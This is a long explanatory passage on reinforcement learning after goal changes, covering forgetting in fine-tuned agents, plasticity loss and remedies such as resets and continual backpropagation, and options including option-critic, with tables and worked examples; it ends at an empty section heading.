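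In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a PPO agent trained from the seventh room onwards, and then from the first room. Its success rate in the seventh room fell considerably until the agent reached that room again, after about 20 million steps, and never fully recovered.

In the third test, on the dungeon game NetHack, the loss of skill had a different cause. The starting policy was a neural network trained to imitate a rule-based program. It scored about 5,200 points but rarely left the first level, because small copying errors added up. Wołczyk and colleagues call this an imperfect cloning gap. The agent had learned something about the deeper levels but hardly ever reached them, so training on the first level eroded what it had learned. After fine-tuning, it scored 647, lower than the 776 of an agent trained from scratch. They note that a slight change in the reward can create the same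 kind of gap.

None of the three experiments changed only the goal. The robot's task gained new stages, the *Montezuma's Revenge* agent began from a different place, and the NetHack agent switched from imitation to earning points. But the mechanism requires only that the agent stops visiting some states while its weights keep changing, and a new goal can also cause this by drawing the agent to another part of the environment.

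In a control experiment, the tasks the robot already knew came before the new ones. The agent practised its old skills in every episode and forgot nothing, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the methods designed to prevent forgetting, or slightly better. Larger networks didn't reliably forget less, across sizes from two to four layers of 256 to 1,024 units.

### Methods that hold on to old skills

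Wołczyk and colleagues added four methods to fine-tuning, all of which penalise or counteract departures from the old policy:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty Σ Fᵢ(θ*ᵢ − θᵢ)², where θ*ᵢ is the old value of weight i, θᵢ its current value, and Fᵢ an estimate of how much the old behaviour depends on it.
- Behavioural cloning stores states from the earlier training and penalises the agent for choosing actions there with different probabilities from the old policy.
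- Kickstarting applies the same penalty in the states that the agent currently visits.
- Episodic memory keeps old experience in the replay buffer permanently. It therefore suits SAC but not PPO.

The table gives scores in NetHack and a measure of transfer for the robot's wall task when one or four unfamiliar tasks come before the two known ones. A transfer of 0 means the agent learned no faster than from scratch, and 1 means it succeeded from the start.

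| Method | NetHack score | Transfer, one new task first | Transfer, four new tasks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | 776 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 647 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | not reported | not reported |

Kickstarting worked best in NetHack because the old policy was a reasonable guide on the first level, where the agent spent its time. It failed on the robot and in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it made the agent imitate the old policy in states the old policy had never learned to handle. With behavioural cloning, which rehearses only states where the old policy was competent, the robot completed all four tasks in 80% of episodes. Storing only 100 samples kept most of the benefit, though performance dropped more at first.

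These gains depend on knowing which old behaviour is still correct. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that the methods can stop an agent from improving if its old policy was poor, and that the states worth protecting may be hard to identify. This is harder when the goal changes. If the goal in the four-room grid moves from the east doorway to the south-west room, penalising departures from the old policy in the start room will keep sending the agent east. The designer would have to protect only the states where the old move still leads to the new goal, which requires knowing the new solution. A new reward can also make an agent drop a skill that it will need later. In NetHack, box-pushing puzzles give no immediate reward but unlock valuable equipment. The fine-tuned agent forgot how to solve them, and kickstarting did little to prevent this because the agent seldom reached the puzzles early in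 training. Behavioural cloning did better because it kept training the agent on them.

### Goal changes that need little new learning

Sometimes a network needs only a very small change to do well on a new goal. In a preliminary experiment, researchers used PPO to train a network of about 5 million weights for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. They then fine-tuned copies for other rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, without changing the game. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the fine-tuned weights into the original network, at most 1% of the total, let it earn as much of the new reward as the fully fine-tuned copy.

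The goal did change, but the change was an easy one. Most of the new rewards were for things that already earned reward or helped the agent in the original game, and the rest were for basic actions used in exploring. The copied weights probably strengthened habits the agent already had. The researchers also looked for an internal representation of the current goal that they could edit directly, and didn't find one. The result also doesn't mean that ordinary training changes only the weights that matter, because the researchers found a sufficient set of weights only after fine-tuning had finished, and they didn't measure how much other behaviour the fine-tuning had damaged.

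Fine-tuning can also cope with repeated goal changes in a small world. In another experiment, a PPO agent in a four-by-four grid earned a large reward for picking up a purple key in one phase and a blue key in the next, alternating about every 246,000 steps. At first, the agent could not learn either goal within one phase. Later, with all ten random seeds, it scored between 0.9 and 0.95 out of 1 on the current goal by the end of most phases, though some runs lost the skill for a few phases before recovering. Because the grid is so small and the keys are in new places every episode, the agent keeps practising the same movements whichever key earns the large reward, and there is no distant region where its skills could decay.

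In *Never Stop Learning*, Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020) started with a real robot arm that had learned to grasp objects from about 608,000 attempts. They changed the lighting, the background, the objects, or the gripper's shape or position, then adapted the robot using at most 800 new attempts per change, under 0.2% of the original data. Its success rate rose from 43% to 98% with the gripper shifted sideways by 10 centimetres, from 50% to 90% on a checkerboard background, and from 49% to 66% with transparent bottles. Networks trained from scratch on the 800 attempts succeeded between 0% and 37% of the time.

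The goal was the same throughout, so this is evidence about changes in conditions. Half of every training sample came from the original data, so the method was a form of episodic memory rather than plain fine-tuning. Even so, when the experimenters continued training on one set of 400 new attempts beyond about 500,000 updates, performance fell below that of the original policy and didn't recover. They attribute this to overfitting on so little new data.

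### Large pretrained models

Wołczyk and colleagues didn't study models with more than a billion weights, or methods that train only some of the weights. Later work on such models found much less forgetting under certain conditions. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train large robot models, which had already learned from pictures, language and demonstrations, on one manipulation task after another. They did nothing to protect performance on earlier tasks. On one set of tasks, average success rose from 57% to 81%, and success on earlier tasks fell by less than one percentage point. Across all their experiments, forgetting stayed below 2%.

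The recipe has three parts: a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning from the model's own attempts, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Removing any one part brought back the damage:

| Version | Average success at the end (%) | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Supervised training on demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 |
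| Small network of 12 million weights | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 |

The small network's forgetting looks modest partly because its success rate started at only about 67%, which left it less to forget. Hu and colleagues also measured how much the updates for a new task fell on weights that mattered for the old ones, using the same kind of estimate as EWC. The overlap was 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one. Each of their tasks came with a written instruction that identified the goal. An agent that is not told that its goal has changed would have a harder problem.

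*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for supervised training. Two large robot models learned new tasks from demonstrations. When they trained only on the new data, they lost most of their success on old tasks, but when they also replayed 20% of the old data, they lost almost none. A few steps of further training restored skills that had seemed lost, so the networks still held part of the knowledge, and testing performance alone would have overstated the damage.

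In language models too, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting depends on how far the new policy moves from the original, and that reinforcement learning tends towards the nearest policy that solves the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to training on data that the model generates itself. A model that learns from its own outputs shifts probability among things it already does, while supervised training can push it towards examples it would almost never have produced. Learning from its own outputs also slows adaptation when a new goal requires behaviour that the old policy has nearly abandoned.

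Reinforcement learning can erode skills even when neither the goal nor the data changes. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a fixed set of problems. For each problem, the model wrote several answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's score with the group's average, so the model learned nothing from a problem when its answers were all right or all wrong. Which problems it learned from changed as the model changed, and it lost the ability to solve some that it had solved before.

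To separate the effect of this shifting practice from the rest of reinforcement learning, they saved correct answers from earlier runs and used them for supervised training. In all six combinations of model and subject, models that saw the answers in their original order forgot more than models that saw them shuffled. Replaying past correct answers during reinforcement learning, much as behavioural cloning does, reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. The exception was a set of number puzzles on which the model trained without replay stopped improving within 150 steps, so it had little to forget. That model no longer produced correct answers to puzzles it had once solved, so it received no signal that could bring them back. It ended up solving 31.8% of the test puzzles, compared with 58.6% for the model trained with replay.

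## How neural networks lose the ability to learn, and what resetting them achieves

An agent that has forgotten a skill can usually relearn it if its neural network still learns as well as it did at the start, but often the network doesn't. Researchers call this decline plasticity loss. Unlike forgetting, which harms performance on old tasks, plasticity loss harms performance on whatever the network trains on next, including tasks it once mastered. An agent with plasticity loss would recover slowly from a goal change even if it had no outdated values to unlearn and explored as widely as a beginner.

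### Four changes inside the network

A network consists of layers of units, and the agents in most of these experiments use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a bias b, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would change the error. When a unit's sum is negative, a small change in its incoming weights leaves its output at 0, so training doesn't adjust them. For example, a unit with a single input between 0 and 1, a weight of 2 and a bias of −0.5 is active whenever the input is above 0.25. If a large update lowers the bias to −2.5, the unit outputs 0 for every input in that range, and training stops adjusting it. The unit is then dead, and it stays dead unless the earlier layers start sending it different inputs.

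Large updates are likely after a goal change, because the prediction errors suddenly grow. Their size also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most agents use Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the standard settings, the first average mostly covers the last ten updates and the second the last thousand. Suppose a weight's gradients have varied around zero with a typical size of 1, and after the goal change they are 10 for ten updates in a row. The tenth step is then 4.6 times the learning rate, whereas a steady gradient would give a step equal to the learning rate. If both averages cover the last hundred updates, the step is only 0.3 times the learning rate. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that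 the standard settings kept producing very large weight changes in PPO, and that the changes were much smaller when both averages covered the same number of updates.

Weights also tend to grow during long training. A change of 0.1 at right angles to a unit's weight vector rotates it by 5.7 degrees if the vector has length 1, but by only 0.6 degrees if it has length 10. A unit with large weights therefore needs many more updates before it responds to different inputs.

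The network's internal features can become redundant as well. The features of a state are the outputs of the last hidden layer, and the network computes its policy or values as simple combinations of them. To measure their variety, researchers record the features for many states in a matrix and calculate its singular values, which give the strength of each independent direction of variation. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total, the effective rank is

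exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18. A low rank may be enough for the current goal. In the four-room grid, an agent that only has to reach the east doorway could rely on features that encode little more than the distance to it. Two cells in different rooms but at the same distance would then have similar features. If the goal moved to the south-west room, the network would have to build new features before it could give those cells different values.

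The last change is in the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. If a single weight w has loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, an update with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 10, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. With h = 30 it overshoots, and its distance from the minimum doubles at every step. Training is therefore stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. If the loss is instead almost flat in nearly every direction, training can usefully change only a few combinations of weights.

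### Atari games, a simulated ant and shuffled grids

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on five Atari games in a repeating cycle. The agent played each game for 20 million frames before moving on, keeping its weights and its replay buffer, which held only the latest million frames. It learned each game fairly well on the first visit. On later visits to most of the games, it learned more slowly and ended with a lower score, until it showed no improvement at all. DQN declined in the same way over a cycle of ten games.

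They compared Rainbow with an agent that learns each game from scratch at every visit. Instead of running this agent, they reused the learning curve from Rainbow's first visit to each game, which is reasonable because a fresh agent should do equally well each time on average. Some of the experiments took 50 days, so they ran each only five times, and they present the results as showing that such failures can happen, not that they always do.

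Measurements inside the network fit the dead-unit explanation. On the agent's tenth visit to the game *Alien*, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, although the prediction error had grown. For an agent that played only *Alien*, the figure was 75%. In the agent that switched games, fewer than 1% of the units in the last hidden layers still had nonzero outputs, and the gradients had almost vanished.

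Switching from one Atari game to another changes the picture and the rules as well as the scoring, so it is far from a pure goal change. Abbas and colleagues also tested a milder change, cycling through different modes of a single game. They found clear plasticity loss in *Breakout* but not in *Freeway* or *Space Invaders*, and in *Freeway* the agent recovered faster each time it returned to a mode. The *Breakout* modes with the worst losses included some that let the player steer or catch the ball, which changes the dynamics.

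Dohare and colleagues trained a PPO agent to control a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, rewarding it mainly for moving forward. They changed only the dynamics. After every 2 million steps, they drew a new value, from 0.02 to 2.00, for the friction between the ant's feet and the floor. Averaged over 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with each one. Making Adam's two moving averages decay at the same rate reduced the decline but did not stop it.

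They then held the friction constant for 50 million steps. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. By then most of the network's units were inactive, the rank of the features had fallen sharply and the weights were still growing. Although the goal and the dynamics stayed the same, the agent's behaviour keeps changing during training, and so does the data its network learns from. Researchers usually stop training on this task at about 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse. An agent that has trained for much longer on one goal may therefore have lost plasticity before the goal changes, in which case its slow recovery would have little to do with the change itself.

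*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) tests a PPO agent in grid-world mazes containing blue jewels worth 1 point and red jewels worth −1. The agent trained for ten rounds, with 100 mazes in each. Between rounds, the experimenters either shuffled the agent's inputs, replaced the mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old. Shuffling changes only what the agent sees. A new maze moves the walls and jewels, which changes both the dynamics and where the agent earns reward, but blue jewels are always good and red ones always bad.

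When the inputs were shuffled or the mazes replaced, an agent that kept its weights ended up performing much worse than one that started each round with a fresh network. The result for replaced mazes is more surprising, because the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones. When the experimenters added mazes instead of replacing them, keeping the old weights helped somewhat in training, but the agent did worse in mazes it had never seen.

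### Which of the changes are causes

In both Rainbow and PPO, inactive units, low rank and large weights occur alongside poor learning. This doesn't show that any of them causes the poor learning, and *AltNet* (2025) still describes the precise cause as unknown. Experiments that change one of these properties at a time are more informative.

The case that dead units cause the loss of plasticity is strong in principle, since a unit with no gradient can't learn. Experiments by Abbas and colleagues also support it. They replaced each ReLU with CReLU, which outputs both max(0, x) and max(0, −x), where x is the unit's summed input. One of the two outputs is active unless x is exactly 0. With this change alone, Rainbow's performance held steady or improved over successive visits in all five games. A version with fewer weights than the original network also kept its plasticity, so CReLU's extra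 outputs don't explain the result.

Dead units do not fully explain why networks lose the ability to learn, however. When Juliani and Ash used several measures together to predict their PPO agents' training performance, the size of the weights remained a significant predictor but the number of dead units did not. The number of dead units did predict performance in unseen mazes. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made plasticity loss worse in an image-classification test, although the dead units, weights and rank looked much the same as without it.

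The evidence that low rank causes plasticity loss is weaker. In the same test, a method called Shrink and Perturb removed almost all of the loss, yet the features had a lower rank than under ordinary training, so low rank alone does not stop a network from learning. The evidence for weight size is stronger, since every method that kept the weights small in that test also reduced the loss of plasticity. A penalty on large weights did this even while the number of dead units kept rising. But small weights did not always prevent the loss in the simulated robots, so weight growth is probably not the only cause.

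The explanation based on curvature has the most detailed theory. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies PPO agents with continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints. The network outputs an average action, and the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ, which often shrinks too early in training. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ and the largest curvature at least in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the lower bound on the gradient rises tenfold and the one on the curvature rises a hundredfold. A learning rate that was safe before can then be far too high.

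They also show that as σ approaches 0, the number of strongly curved directions is at most the number of action dimensions times the number of samples in a batch. For the ant, which has eight joints, a batch of 64 samples gives at most 512 such directions, while one layer of its network has more than 65,000 weights. The loss of exploration that keeps an agent from finding a new goal may therefore also damage its network. In their experiments, several existing remedies for plasticity loss worked by indirectly affecting σ.

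Gradient size is a poor test of plasticity. In Rainbow, the gradients vanish as the network stops learning, while in PPO with little noise they grow. Juliani and Ash found no significant relationship between performance and gradient size on its own.

### What the remedies do to the network

Weight penalties add a term such as λΣw² to the loss, so every update also pulls the weights towards 0. A variant called regenerative regularisation uses λΣ(w − w₀)², which pulls each weight towards w₀, its value before training. Elastic weight consolidation has a similar form but pulls the weights towards the solution to an old task. A designer who wants both memory and plasticity has to balance the two.

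In the ant experiments, the plain penalty kept PPO learning only when it was strong, but the weights were then so small that the agent never committed to the best way of walking. The penalty also did not fully prevent the decline in a simulated two-legged walker.

Shrink and Perturb multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 and adds a little random noise, which can revive dead units. In the version that did best for Juliani and Ash, each update keeps a fraction 1 − 10⁻⁶ of the old weight and adds 10⁻⁶ times a newly drawn one. After a million updates, 37% of an original weight would remain if gradient updates didn't maintain it. The best combination across their tests paired this method with layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's summed inputs to a fixed average and spread so that they can't all become negative. Layer normalisation alone restored performance in training,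 but with shuffled inputs it did worse than no remedy in mazes the agent had not seen.

Reinitialisation can also target single units. In continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, each unit's utility is a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. The algorithm regularly replaces the least useful units. A new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0, so adding it doesn't immediately change the network's behaviour. Because its utility also starts at 0, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In one image-classification network, the algorithm replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates. Combined with a light weight penalty, continual backpropagation let PPO control the ant through repeated friction changes with little or no loss of plasticity.

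A similar method, ReDo, periodically resets units whose activity falls below a threshold. In a preliminary comparison on the ant, it did better than plain PPO but worse than the weight penalty.

A full reset replaces all the weights with random ones. It restores plasticity completely but erases everything the network has learned, so it works best for an agent with a large replay buffer, which can relearn its task from stored experience. But after a goal change, the buffer contains rewards for the old goal. A reset agent that trains on them will learn the old goal again, unless the designer discards the stored rewards or recalculates them. PPO agents keep no replay buffer, so they have to relearn from scratch after a full reset.

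Juliani and Ash found that resetting only the last layer failed under all three kinds of change. Plasticity injection, another partial reset, adds a fresh trainable copy of the last layer without altering the current output. It did worse than doing nothing in all three.

A full reset removes a nearly deterministic policy and outdated values along with dead units and large weights, so an agent that recovers faster after one has not necessarily suffered from plasticity loss. Methods such as continual backpropagation separate these causes better because they renew the network's ability to learn but leave its current values and policy almost unchanged. If one of them speeds up recovery, plasticity loss was probably part of the problem.

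Work on remedies in 2026 has concentrated on keeping gradients useful. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms of plasticity loss and proposes Sample Weight Decay to counter weakening gradients. *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each new reward by a factor that rises slowly during training and leaves stored rewards unchanged. At a rate of 2% per 100,000 steps, the newest reward in a buffer of a million steps counts about 22% more than an equal reward at the oldest end. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it enlarges the gradients, which should leave fewer units inactive. The method improved average scores by 11.5% on 30 Atari games with DQN and by 18.5% on eight simulated robot tasks with SAC.

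These gains may not come from plasticity alone. Lee and colleagues argue that the extra weight on recent rewards also speeds up adaptation, and after a goal change it could help an agent discard its old value estimates.

Remedies for plasticity loss help little when something else limits learning. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC agents on three control tasks with random noise in the observations and actions. These remedies helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the noise in the observations. In the hardest settings, however, unstable value estimates did more damage than plasticity loss. Adding layer normalisation to resets gave worse results than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

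### When the damage depends on the previous task

If plasticity loss were the main reason for slow recovery, an agent that can't learn its second task should also struggle with its third. Ahn and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm. They trained SAC and PPO agents for 3 million steps on each of three tasks, in order: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing an object around a wall, and closing a window. Agents trained from scratch learn the last two easily. After the sweeping task, both algorithms completely failed to learn to push the object around the wall, but they then learned to close the window much better. A network that had lost its general ability to learn would be unlikely to recover by itself, although closing a window may be easier for a damaged network to learn.

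The usual measures of plasticity loss did not explain the failure. During the pushing task, the networks had many inactive units and a low feature rank, which are signs of plasticity loss. But their weights were still changing a lot and the loss surface still curved in many directions, which are signs against it. Ahn and colleagues then tried a remedy for each measure. They used ReDo for the inactive units, the InFeR penalty to preserve the feature rank, CReLU to counter shrinking weight changes, and a penalty to keep the weight distribution close to a fresh network's. With all four, success at the pushing task stayed far below a fresh agent's. Outdated values and a policy fixed on sweeping would also do harm that depends on the pair of tasks, and none of these remedies is meant to correct them.

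In the 780 two-task runs mentioned earlier, which cover 39 pairs of tasks, the harm depended on the tasks, their order and the algorithm. With SAC, pushing tasks did little harm when they came first but were harmed when they came second. Sweeping tasks both caused harm and were harmed. Plate-sliding tasks were rarely affected in either position. Overall, the harm was greater with PPO than with SAC.

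Ahn and colleagues' method, Reset and Distill, trains an actor and critic from scratch on each task by trial and error, instead of fine-tuning. A second actor then learns to imitate the first from recorded states and action probabilities, without acting in the environment. It also trains on a small stored sample from every earlier task so that it doesn't forget those tasks. The method then resets the first actor and the critic for the next task.

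The table shows results for a sequence of tasks that Ahn and colleagues chose because the tasks interfere badly with one another. Transfer is the success rate after training on a task minus that of an agent trained from scratch, averaged over the tasks. Forgetting is the average drop from the best earlier success rate to the final one.

| Method | SAC: transfer | SAC: forgetting | PPO: transfer | PPO: forgetting |
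|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.62 | 0.33 |
| Behavioural cloning of old tasks | −0.51 | 0.01 | −0.61 | 0.04 |
| Behavioural cloning with CReLU | −0.56 | 0.07 | −0.61 | 0.00 |
| Behavioural cloning with InFeR | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| Reset and Distill | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Behavioural cloning nearly eliminated forgetting but did not help agents learn new tasks, so forgetting and difficulty learning new tasks are separate problems. Adding remedies for plasticity loss barely helped, except for a modest gain with InFeR in PPO. Reset and Distill brought transfer close to zero, meaning its agents learned new tasks about as well as fresh agents.

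Resetting can do little more than that, because each new task starts from random weights. In the four-room grid, a reset agent would avoid the long delay when the goal moves to the south-west room, but it would also lose its head start when the goal moves just beyond the old doorway. The designer must also know when the task has changed and train the network again.

An earlier method, Progress and Compress, is meant to keep the head start by feeding features from old tasks into the new network. Ahn and colleagues tested it with and without resets, and its agent still struggled with the pushing task even when they reset the new network, so the old features must have caused the difficulty. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more flexible method. At each new task, the agent briefly tries three starting points (the fine-tuned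 network, a random one, and one that combines knowledge from all earlier tasks) and continues with whichever does best in a statistical test. This uses some early experience, but it can keep positive transfer where there is any.

Agents can also stop making progress on new tasks while their networks are still learning. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid world in which the agent is shown a goal object and has to make it by combining other objects in the right order. The mazes and recipes change over ten successive sets of tasks, but the rules for combining objects stay the same. With 256 combinations of maze and recipe structure in each set, the PPO agent's success rate at the end of a set rose from 69% in the first to 94% in the tenth. With 65,536 combinations, it barely changed between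 the third set (79%) and the tenth (81%).

Yet over the same period, the second agent's success on the first set rose from 77% to 93% without further practice on it. Its network was still learning, but mostly what the sets had in common. Continual backpropagation, replay of old tasks, and a separate output layer for each set all failed to restore progress on the new sets, and larger networks showed the same pattern. Seth and colleagues conclude that plasticity loss alone doesn't explain these results, and suggest that early experience may bias what an agent can learn later.

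### Changing the task gradually

Almost all of these experiments switch tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, asked how much of the damage comes from the switch itself. They used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. In one test, a network had to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, with new random labels for each task. After about 50 abrupt switches, accuracy had fallen from 100% to the level of guessing.

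They then inserted intermediate versions between tasks, in which the old labels faded step by step into complete uncertainty and the new labels emerged in the same way. With one halfway step, the decline was milder. With 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect through most of the sequence, with slight losses only after about 35 tasks. In a text task where the network had to learn a new cipher each time, gradually raising the share of examples from the new task also preserved performance. In both tests, the largest curvature stayed lower when the change was gradual.

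Liu and Mou explain this by the shape of the loss. After training, the weights lie at the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape. An abrupt switch replaces the whole landscape and may leave the weights in a poor spot, while a gradual switch moves the valley slowly enough for gradient descent to follow. Their proof assumes that each small step of the gradual switch only slightly stretches or rotates the landscape, and that training reaches the bottom before the next step. Random relabelling doesn't obviously meet the first condition, so the experiments support the explanation more than the proof does.

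A designer who controls the reward could imitate this by training on (1 − α)R₀ + αR₁, where R₀ is the old reward function, R₁ is the new one, and α rises slowly from 0 to 1. Liu and Mou did not test this, and it would do little for an agent that has stopped exploring. At the junction from the earlier example, the blended reward is 1 − α for turning left and α for turning right, so turning right becomes the better choice once α passes one half, but an agent that never turns right would not discover this.

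## Options: reusable sub-policies chosen by a higher-level policy

A full reset also erases knowledge that still holds after the goal changes, such as how to reach each doorway in the four-room grid. Options store this knowledge separately from the choice of where to go. An agent with options can choose "go to the west doorway" as if it were one action, and a lower-level policy chooses each step.

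### What an option consists of

Sutton and colleagues define an option by three parts:

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The internal policy π chooses the actions while the option runs.
- The termination rule β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

An option for opening doors, for instance, could start wherever there is a door, reach for the handle and turn it, and stop once the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can compare actions and longer options on the same scale. A policy over options picks an option, lets it run until it stops, and then picks again.

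The Q-learning update needs only a small change. Suppose option o starts in state s, runs for k steps, collects rewards r₁ to r_k and stops in state s′. Then

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ r_k + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

where the maximum runs over the options o′ available in s′. If k is 1, this is ordinary Q-learning. The factor γᵏ makes slow options less attractive. With γ = 0.9, reaching a state worth 0.5 is worth 0.36 if the option takes three steps and 0.22 if it takes eight. A single update also carries information back over the whole stretch, while one-step Q-learning moves it back by one cell.

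### A new goal at a doorway

Sutton and colleagues gave their agent eight hand-made options, two for each room. Each option takes the agent along a short path to one of the room's two doorways and ends there. The agent can start the option from anywhere in the room or from the other doorway, so it has two doorway options to choose from in every state.

Suppose that moves always succeed and that the start is seven steps from the north doorway and six from the west doorway. The north doorway is seven steps from both the east and west doorways, and the south doorway is eight steps from the west doorway and six from the east doorway. The reward is first at the east doorway and then moves to the south doorway. The table gives the correct values of the agent's choices before and after the change, leaving out the two goal doorways.

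| Where the agent chooses | Option | Goal at the east doorway | Goal at the south doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to the north doorway | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Start | Go to the west doorway | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| North doorway | Go to the east doorway | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| North doorway | Go to the west doorway | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| West doorway | Go to the south doorway | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| West doorway | Go to the north doorway | 0.25 | 0.14 |

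Every value in the table changes, but the options stay the same. "Go to the west doorway" still takes the same six moves from the start, and "go to the south doorway" takes the same eight moves after that. The agent only has to learn which option to choose, which takes eight estimates, two for the start and two for each doorway that isn't the goal. A flat learner, which chooses single actions without options, keeps an estimate for each of four moves in 103 cells, or 412 in all.

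In the first episode after the change, the agent follows its old preferences to the north doorway and then to the east one, where it finds no reward. Every earlier episode ended there, so the agent has never chosen an option at that doorway. Its value estimates for both options there are 0, so it picks one at random. If it picks the south doorway, it reaches the new goal six steps later. When the agent chooses at random 10% of the time, it reaches the new goal this way in about 45% of first episodes (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5). The flat agent in the corridor, by contrast, had to make about ten unlikely moves in a row.

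If the agent goes back north instead, old values can trap it as they did in the corridor. It may walk back and forth between the two doorways until the old estimate fades or a random choice takes it elsewhere. With options, the agent still has outdated values, but it has fewer of them to correct, and one random choice can take it across a whole room.

Options help most clearly when the agent plans with a known model of them instead of learning by trial. In that case, Sutton and colleagues found that one sweep of calculations gave accurate values to every cell in the rooms next to a doorway goal, and a second sweep reached the whole grid. With single moves, accurate values spread by one cell per sweep.

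### A new goal where no option leads

Now suppose the reward moves to the middle of the south-west room. The doorway options stop only at doorways, and if moves always succeed, the agent crosses the room on the same path every time. If the new goal isn't on that path, the agent never reaches it, however long it trains.

The usual solution is to let the agent choose single moves as well as doorway options. It can then reach the west doorway with one choice and learn the last few steps cell by cell. Sutton and colleagues compared three agents, one with single moves, one with doorway options and one with both, on a doorway goal and on a goal in the middle of a room. In their grid, a move goes in the wrong direction one time in three, so even the agent with only doorway options sometimes reached the second goal by chance. Both agents with options reached either goal much sooner than the agent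 with only single moves, even in the first episode. They stayed ahead on the doorway goal. On the goal inside a room, the agent with only doorway options ended up worst, and the agent with both had a smaller lead.

Each agent in that experiment learned its goal from scratch, so the results show that one set of options can serve two goals but don't measure how fast a trained agent switches from one goal to the other. The experimenters also wrote the options themselves, so the agents didn't have to discover them. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, that discovering options takes computation and possibly extra experience, and that a poorly matched set can slow learning or rule out the best policy.

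### Learning options from the reward

For most tasks, nobody knows in advance which options to write. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced option-critic, a method that learns them from the task's own reward. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent can start any option in any state, and it learns the options' internal policies, their termination rules and the policy over options at the same time.

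Its critic estimates Q(s, o), the value of running option o from state s, and Q(s, o, a), the value of taking action a there while o is running. The internal policy, with weights θ, follows a policy-gradient rule:

θ ← θ + α Q(s, o, a) ∇ ln π(a|s, o)

When the agent arrives in the next state s′, it either continues with the option or stops and chooses again. Choosing again is worth V(s′). The termination rule, with weights ϑ, follows

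ϑ ← ϑ − α [Q(s′, o) − V(s′)] ∇β(s′)

If the current option is worth less than a fresh choice, the bracket is negative and the option becomes more likely to stop in that state. If it is worth more, the option becomes less likely to stop.

Both rules depend on the reward, so when the goal moves, option-critic starts changing the options as well as the policy that chooses among them. An option that led to the old goal from every cell selects the wrong actions near the new one. Hand-made doorway options don't have this problem because they were designed without using the reward.

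### Why the options shrink

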